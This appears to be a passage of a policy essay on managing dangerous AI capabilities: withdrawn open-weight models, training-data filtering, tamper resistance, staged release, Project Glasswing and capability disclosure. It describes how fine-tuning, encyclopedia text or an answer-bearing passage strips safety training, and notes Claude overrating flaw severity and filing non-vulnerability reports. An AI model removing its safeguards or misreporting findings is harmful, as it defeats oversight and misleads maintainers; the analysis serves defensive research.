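Suppose OpenAI published a corrected gpt-oss-120b, and several years later 13% of downloads were still of the flawed version, as is now the case with Log4j. If total downloads stayed at 4.34 million a month, people would still be downloading the flawed model about 564,000 times a month.

Sonatype's 13% can't be used to estimate how many flawed copies would remain from the 37.8 million downloads, because it is a share of the downloads people made when a fix had been available for years. People made the 37.8 million downloads before this hypothetical fix existed, so every copy that came from them would start out flawed. Nobody would know how many of those copies their owners had since deleted or replaced.

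Neither calculation can measure misuse. Suppose 100,000 people hold the old model and 50 of them want to use it to cause serious harm. If 87% of holders install the update, 13,000 old copies remain, probably including those of all 50 would-be attackers. If a publicity campaign then raised the figure to 99%, only 1,000 old copies would remain, but the same 50 people could still have theirs.

The Log4j percentage is a rough guide to danger because each patched server is one fewer for criminals to break into. A similar percentage would be a poorer guide to the danger from a jailbroken model, because a single copy can answer any number of questions and its owner can give it to others. A developer could still track what share of new downloads are the corrected version, and how many hosts and suppliers have switched to it, to see whether hospitals and similar users are getting the fix. To estimate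 the remaining danger from misuse, the developer would have to find out what the old version lets an attacker do that other available tools do not.

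## Protecting open-weight models when updates cannot be enforced

A developer that learns of a danger in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, warn users of the old one, and ask hosting sites to take it down. Each step works only if other people cooperate. Since 2024, Microsoft has withdrawn at least two open models that other people quickly put back online.

### Two models that Microsoft withdrew

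On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The company had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing it required before release, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

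Microsoft had used the Apache 2.0 licence, so these people were free to share their copies. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* showed that one copy of the largest version still had 9,808 downloads a month in July 2026. Companies kept offering the model too. One host, OctoAI, published its own *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* while still inviting customers to try the model. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* says no provider has served it since November 18, 2026, which implies that at least one did until then, 31 months after the withdrawal. The last host probably dropped it because few people still wanted such an old model.

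Hosts had little reason to help because Microsoft had only skipped a test and had not discovered a danger. The company had a stronger case against VibeVoice, a model that generates up to 90 minutes of realistic speech in as many as four voices. Microsoft released VibeVoice in August 2025 and removed the code less than two weeks later because people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the company's *VibeVoice* (2025). It also deleted the larger version of the model from Hugging Face.

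A user posted a backup of the code and models the same day, according to a project description on the software-sharing site PyPI (2025). The description also quotes Microsoft's original promise to keep the project offline until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition for copies it did not control. Its current notice omits the promise, and the company's page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

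Some people save models in case developers withdraw them. One user archived a Microsoft image model before it was removed from the company's page, then posted an unmodified copy on Hugging Face as *Mage-Flow*. A withdrawal can also draw attention to the model from people who would otherwise have ignored it. Similarly, when a developer warns hospitals to replace a particular version, attackers also learn that it is worth keeping.

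Hosting sites could do more to limit the spread of harmful models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that deepfake makers archived more than 5,000 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The models broke the site's rules on sexual content, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple removal requests. *Monet* (2026) examined image models made for harmful services and found 3,820 archived files in 942 Hugging Face repositories. Most of these repositories had no meaningful description, which makes harmful models harder to notice on a site that relies heavily on user reports.

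However, only 424 accounts had uploaded all those files, few enough for Hugging Face to investigate by hand.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Since withdrawal is unreliable, most of the protection has to be in place before anyone can download the weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model. Refusal training only teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and an attacker who undoes that training regains access to the knowledge.

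O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on data without most of the material related to biological threats.

The filter began with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier could screen the rest and keep the harmless ones, such as an article that mentioned a pathogen only in passing. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

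The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main phase of training, they discarded every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of all documents. They used the classifier only in the milder of their two filters, to keep more harmless documents in the final phase.

The researchers measured the results with multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology that is fairly harmless by itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores in general knowledge, reading or common sense.

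The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, making 10,000 small adjustments to their weights using about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material.

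| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Knew less than the unfiltered model | Slightly better than filtering |
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering |
| Further training on harmless text | No loss of protection | Quickly stopped working |
| Further training on text about biological threats | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
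| A passage that contained the answer | Did not stop the model from using it | Often stopped the model from using it |
| Harmful training combined with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

The passage test exposed the main weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, asking for ones that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract but would find hard without it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so someone could get around the filter by connecting a model to a search engine. The researchers reply that a person who can find the abstract can read it without the model's help. That is persuasive for a single fact, but a more capable model might combine many papers into a plan that the person could not have worked out, and the experiment did not test this.

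Filtering also does little to stop behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abuse or agreeing to a harmful request. The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### How much protection filtering gives

The results look impressive compared with those for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning models on fewer than 100 examples.

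Comparing 100 examples with 300 million tokens exaggerates the advantage of filtering, because the figures come from different models and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they attacked all their models in the same way. There is still good reason to expect a large difference, because unlearning often only hides knowledge that a little training can uncover, whereas an attacker has to supply a filtered model with the missing material.

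Even the filtered models offered only modest protection in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect training material to be a greater obstacle than computing power. The relatively harmless material they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to obtain. The difficulty of getting such material would hinder an amateur much more than a government laboratory.

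It is also unclear whether filtering works as well on leading models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, another team found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The paper suggests that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

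Filtering training data is more promising for biological weapons than for the exploit-writing that led to Fable 5's suspension. A model learns to attack software from much of the same material it needs to learn to write and repair software, so removing that material could make it a poor programmer.

In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) consider careful selection of training data harder to remove from a published model than any other current safeguard. They are probably right, but the expert agreement is less independent than it appears, because Stephen Casper, who led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and helped write the November 2025 update.

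### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model. One method is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the safeguard withstands them better. Circuit breaking and unlearning are meant to make the dangerous knowledge unusable.

So far, these methods have added little tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes research that broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten examples unrelated to the knowledge developers had tried to remove.

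People can remove a safeguard by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to defeat circuit breaking. The supplier of a hospital chatbot could do the same by fine-tuning its model on medical letters, and might not notice unless it repeated the safety tests.

These methods can still be worth combining with filtering, which has different weaknesses. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to sample questions in the prompt and to direct interference with their internal activity. But no combination withstood an attack that used both harmful training and a passage containing the answer.

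Some researchers are also trying to confine a dangerous capability to one part of a model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the release. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation. According to the framework, researchers have demonstrated confinement only at small scale and have not shown that encryption works for the largest models.

### Testing the most dangerous version

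A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish may miss what an attacker could turn it into. To find out more, the developer can train a private copy for harmful tasks, measure how much that copy could help with, for example, a cyberattack, and compare the result with publicly available tools. If the altered copy is much more dangerous than those tools, the developer can still keep the weights private.

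In 2025, OpenAI researchers tested open-weight models by adapting them for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models. Under the framework, such tests are necessary before an open release. The framework also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, so a developer cannot safely rely on results from a small version.

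Testers need to put in as much effort as a serious attacker might. A safeguard could pass a test of a few dozen steps but fail after several hundred. The framework distinguishes ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Testing only what an ordinary user could do would be misleading, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

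As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, these tests show only the minimum that an attacker could extract, since someone else may have a better method. The framework's claim that they give an upper bound is therefore too strong. A bad result is a strong reason to withhold a model, while a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe to release.

### Staged release and tracing

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group first and publishes the weights later, if at all. Until it publishes the weights, it can still change the safeguards, delay the release or cancel it.

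Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's potential for misuse. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, and other users then got access through Z.AI's servers. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. For a model that is good at computer attacks, such a delay also gives defenders time to fix their software.

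Later tests by Anthropic researchers showed that the staged release did not produce safeguards that were hard to bypass. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents the release as a good example, and the framework gives no figures for what the partners found or what the delay achieved. The case shows that a leading open-weight developer can release a model in stages, but it is weak evidence that doing so prevents harm.

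Developers can prepare to trace a model after release by putting a watermark, a hidden pattern, into its weights. Some watermarks remain detectable after modification. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to infer whether one came from the other, which could help hosts identify the unlabelled copies that *Monet* found. If a site discovered an altered model built for abuse, it could look for others from the same source.

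According to the framework, people can defeat both methods with some effort. Tracing also cannot disable a copy. It is most useful for finding public copies and for learning how people misused one model before the developer releases the next.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

These safeguards are imperfect and no one can recall published weights, so some researchers want stricter tests before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and proposes several levels of openness, with developers publishing weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Now, one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after minimal checks.

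Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. They also doubt that licences can prevent misuse, because people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. They acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

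Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights addresses the wrong problem. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. Researchers used such a service to compromise the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also compromised Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent this kind of attack.

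This is a good reason to regulate hosted fine-tuning, but it does not make the two kinds of access equally dangerous. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples, test the altered model, and keep its usual controls over it. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can do none of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the checks that companies use now.

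Gomes makes a stronger case about independence. One study he cites found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI models usually need. Another estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters. Countries that cannot train an advanced model can still download one, adapt it to their own language and keep their data at home. Users who rely on a hosted model can lose it because of a dispute in another country, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026.

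Restrictions would also hinder research. Some work on how models function requires access to the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering affects them. A rule that covered only the most capable models would not restrict small experiments like theirs, but it could make it harder for outside researchers to test whether the results hold for larger models, unless developers gave them private access.

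Gomes's evidence that restrictions push people towards less visible alternatives is less convincing. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people evade some restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights.

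A more serious problem with restriction is that another developer may soon publish an equally capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones. A company that restricts its model may therefore delay access to a dangerous capability by only a few months. Defenders could still make good use of those months, but a longer delay would require agreement among developers in several countries.

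The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Gomes supports safety tests and staged release, and Özcan and colleagues want developers to share models that they can show are safe. They differ over models that remain dangerous. Özcan and colleagues would restrict or withhold them, while Gomes wants controls in the computing hardware, including chips that can prove what they are running. These controls would take years to spread, and Gomes acknowledges that older chips without them are a problem. A developer deciding today whether to publish a dangerous model cannot rely on hardware controls, so withholding the weights is the safer choice.

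### What the November 2026 framework asks of developers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, is meant to preserve the benefits of openness while requiring more caution before release. It is voluntary and applies only to models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the leading models.

Open-weight models need a lower threshold for danger. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one, because the developer cannot monitor or stop its use. Developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after fine-tuning, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should test again after any important change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release. They should also check whether small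 increases in risk have added up to a large one.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional measures by the developer and hosting sites | The developer limits access or releases the model in stages |
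| Red | Unacceptable | The developer suspends or postpones the release |

The green zone's standard is demanding because a developer must count the risk from versions that other people have deliberately made harmful. But the framework sets no numerical limit. Instead, the developer makes an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's ability to cope, so a company eager to release its model could follow every step and still choose the zone it wanted. Outside auditors would be a better check if they could publish their disagreement before the release.

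Under the framework, the threshold can also depend on how well prepared the society receiving the model is. This makes sense for a service offered in one country, but anyone in the world can download published weights. A developer that applied this part of the framework to an open-weight model would have to set the threshold for the least prepared countries the model could affect.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, it would be too late to suspend the release. Under the framework, hosting sites, companies using the model and wider society would then have to reduce the danger.

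## Responding to a dangerous capability that no update removes

Suppose a developer retrains its safety classifiers until nobody can get its model to plan an attack on a water company's pumps. The model still has the capability, and a rival developer may soon release one with the same capability and weaker safeguards, so the pumps are not much safer than before.

A developer can try to repair the safeguard that failed in a jailbreak, but a dangerous capability is not a fault in the model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is good at attacking software because it is good at coding and reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic could have deleted the model, but that June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

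During the Log4Shell emergency, Apache fixed the library while CISA told organisations to find and protect their own systems. When no update can remove a dangerous capability from an AI model, the only remaining response is to tell the people an attacker might target to protect themselves. Most of them have no connection with the model's developer.

An embargo on a software flaw can end when the patch is ready. Because no patch removes a dangerous capability, a sensible embargo on one would end when the likely targets are protected or when someone else has the same capability, whichever comes first. The developer can't be sure when a rival will have it.

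### Project Glasswing

A model that can find software flaws can find them for the people who fix them. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026 and gave 11 launch partners access to Mythos Preview: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j.

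Anthropic acknowledged in June that the first group of partners underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, points out that the original partners did not include OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He expected the project to reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable infrastructure at first and to protect American interests before others.

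Before the announcement, maintainers had patched a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had them when it published the hash.

In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the Firefox browser. Volunteers on open-source projects were much slower, and had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

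The gap between finding flaws and patching them was still large in the autumn. Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight. It warns that those patches may not be widely installed.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted in a separate ledger that Anthropic publishes. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had reported a similar mismatch in September, with 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The two records evidently count fixes differently, and Anthropic has not reconciled them. Even by the higher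 count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

Some of the reports were also less useful than one would expect from the totals. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

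Anthropic's own figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only findings that outside security firms had reviewed. It includes real bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The company also sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, and had sent 1,129 by late May. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends such reports to open-source projects that sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This warns projects sooner but leaves volunteers to sort real flaws from false reports.

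Garrity's criticism is not always fair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 numbered flaws it attributes to Anthropic. A low number is the desired result for a project meant to find flaws before attackers do, but Garrity treats it as a sign of hype.

The stronger criticism is that Anthropic sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities much more than their repair. It now holds thousands of unreported findings that would be valuable to a thief. The partners' head start was also short. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, nine weeks after the project began, and by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which is also good at cyberattacks.

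### The December 2026 cryptography statement

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government before telling the public and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

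The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so fixing one program would not remove them. Everyone who uses the weak algorithms has to switch to others, much as everyone who ran Log4j had to replace it. The US standards agency NIST has already published post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards.

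Switching away from weak algorithms takes time even for companies that know what is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will probably need longer. If the weak algorithms keep data secret, some damage may also be impossible to undo, because an attacker can copy encrypted records now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

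Official warnings were confusing. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though readers had to work that out themselves.

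Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a deliberately shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing the methods was reasonable because nobody was exposed, but many people were exposed in December.

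Neither Mythos Preview nor the models behind the December findings were in general release, so Anthropic and OpenAI could decide who used the capability while they warned others. The two cases are only a partial guide for a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model the public can already use.

OpenAI's Astra is a closer case. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. A developer can therefore offer a model to everyone and one of its capabilities to a few, although OpenAI knew about this capability before the release.

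### A proposal for reporting capabilities

The fullest plan for handling discoveries of dangerous capabilities is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote *Deep Ignorance*). Dual-use capabilities could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. O'Brien's group interviewed 66 experts and adapted the process that security researchers use for software flaws.

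| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | The developer, a hired or government tester, or an independent researcher | Reports evidence to the coordinator, and to the developer if someone else made the discovery |
| Coordinator | Preferably an office in the US government | Sorts reports by subject and urgency and passes the important ones to defenders |
| Defender | Government agencies, AI companies, and others such as cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order | Confirms the danger, limits access and strengthens likely targets |

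Each kind of risk would have a lead agency, which would bring together the other agencies, companies and experts needed to respond. A report about cyberattacks on power stations might go to CISA, and one about viruses to the health department. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinating office would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

One proposal is to sort reports by the action they require instead of giving each a CVSS-style score. CISA already sorts software flaws this way, using labels such as "track", "attend" and "act". For a dangerous capability, such labels would be more useful than a score because the coordinator mainly has to decide whom to call and how soon.

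The plan works only if attackers do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. If they know about it and can get such a model, they can use the capability before defenders are ready.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical company that discovers, partway through training, that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and government agencies use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. Glasswing's results suggest this ending is optimistic. After seven months, open-source maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic reported, and many patches had not yet reached the machines that needed them.

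The proposal built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The division of work between finders, coordinator and defenders does not depend on that order, but the coordinator would need new legal authority.

### A capability found after release

Both scenarios that O'Brien and colleagues work through start before the model's release. Suppose instead that a university researcher is testing a hosted model that has been public for three months. She connects it to a simulator and discovers that the model can take control of a type of pump that hundreds of water companies use. Her requests look like ordinary engineering questions, so she does not need a jailbreak.

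The researcher may have trouble reporting the capability, because bounty programmes reward people for getting past safeguards, and she has not got past any. Incident-reporting laws would probably not help either, since no harm has occurred. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers create a clear route for reporting capabilities and have staff who can send the reports to the right experts. The researcher would then tell both the developer and the coordinator.

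Anyone with an account could already use the capability, so the developer would first have to limit access. It could block requests about industrial equipment for everyone except verified engineers and security staff. It could also search past traffic for anyone who had tried to use the capability. If it kept records for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, it would have none from the first two months.

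A sudden block might reveal the problem. Engineers who program pumps would notice that the model had stopped helping them, and some might guess why. The developer could hide the reason by blocking a wider range of requests, but more people would then lose a useful tool.

Meanwhile, the coordinator would notify the pump manufacturer and the agency responsible for water systems. The manufacturer could use the model to look for related flaws while preparing a patch, and water companies could disconnect the pumps from the internet. The coordinator should also have other developers' models tested, because restricting one model achieves little if others have the same capability.

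O'Brien and colleagues' plan would work fairly well here if the developer acted within days and no freely available model had the same capability. It would work badly if the government began by restricting the whole model, as it did with Fable 5, because the manufacturer would then lose access too.

Now suppose the model is open-weight. Its developer cannot limit access to existing copies or find out whether anyone has already attacked a pump. The only remaining protection is that attackers may not know what the model can do, and any of them could discover it the next day.

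The coordinator should therefore warn the manufacturer and the water companies immediately, even if government experts are still checking the report. The first warning should recommend steps that do not need a patch, such as disconnecting the pumps. It need not name the model, since a water company can disconnect a pump without knowing which model is involved. If the report turned out to be wrong, the companies would have lost some convenience, which is much less serious than losing control of a water supply.

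Open weights do give defenders one advantage. The manufacturer can download the model and start testing its own products the same day, without applying to a programme like Glasswing. But the manufacturer has to know that the model is worth trying, so the coordinator would need to tell it privately.

A dangerous capability may also appear long after an open-weight model's release, when someone adds tools to the model or trains it further. The coordinator would need to accept reports about these altered versions, even though the original developer may not know about them. O'Brien and colleagues would begin with the most advanced models and widen the system later. That is reasonable for a small office starting out, but it could miss an older model that someone has improved.

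Dangerous biological capabilities are harder to respond to. In O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario, a design tool can produce viruses that look unlike any known virus but behave similarly. Companies that make DNA to order generally screen for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, so they might make the DNA for one of these viruses by mistake. The response would include new screening methods and faster work on vaccines.

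These measures could take much longer than a software patch, and the scenario assumes that others could build a similar tool within six to 12 months. The developer of a hosted tool could restrict use to known laboratories while the work continued. If the tool were open-weight, the DNA companies would become the main barrier, and they would need to improve their screening before they had a well-tested method.

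### Whom to warn, and how much to tell them

Early access favours large firms. Glasswing's partners could secure their products before their smaller competitors could, and some of them sell security services. Anthropic defends this by arguing that fixing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with companies like Apple and Microsoft. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, if the clinic installs the update.

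The defence doesn't cover software that only a few organisations use. A safer web browser doesn't protect a control system built for one water company 20 years ago. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security teams can apply to join, but many small organisations don't have one.

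It is also awkward for one company to decide who gets protected first, especially when the candidates include its rivals and customers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. That body could choose organisations by how many people an attack on them would harm and how little they could do to protect themselves. The second test would have brought in water companies and hospitals much earlier.

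Public warnings reach the organisations that early access leaves out, but they contain much less information. In June, intelligence officials told boards and executives to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published a letter with a similar warning about threats to hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. A hospital manager who read both would know that the threat was urgent, but not which of the hospital's systems to fix first.

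The cryptography statement leaves a similar gap. Organisations can follow its advice to move to the post-quantum standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak. But few can replace everything at once, and they cannot start with the most exposed systems without knowing which those are. The Rupture Brief gives the example of bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments using elliptic-curve cryptography. The statement does not reveal whether the weaknesses affect this kind of cryptography, so bitcoin owners cannot tell whether the warning applies to them.

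Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason for saying so little. Naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, and many systems would remain exposed for months or years. Even the short statement helps attackers somewhat, because they now know that there is something to find, that an AI model can help find it, and that it is not in the new standards.

Complete silence would probably have been worse. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could do the same and might not tell anyone. The companies point out that laboratories outside America are doing this research too. Without a warning, most organisations would have kept their slower schedules for replacing the old algorithms, and an attacker who made the discovery independently would have found more systems still using them.

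The companies' decision to withhold the method is easy to defend, since almost nobody needs it to protect a system. Their decision to withhold the algorithm's name is harder for outsiders to judge, because it depends on how difficult the attack is to rediscover once someone knows which algorithm it targets. The companies could have published a hash of their findings, as Anthropic did for the Glasswing flaws, so that outsiders could later check what the companies knew and when.

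They could also have set a date for naming the algorithm, or at least the kinds of system that use it, but the statement contains no such date. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their own systems to fix first and plan to finish by the middle of 2027, while everyone they have not told has to guess which systems to fix first.
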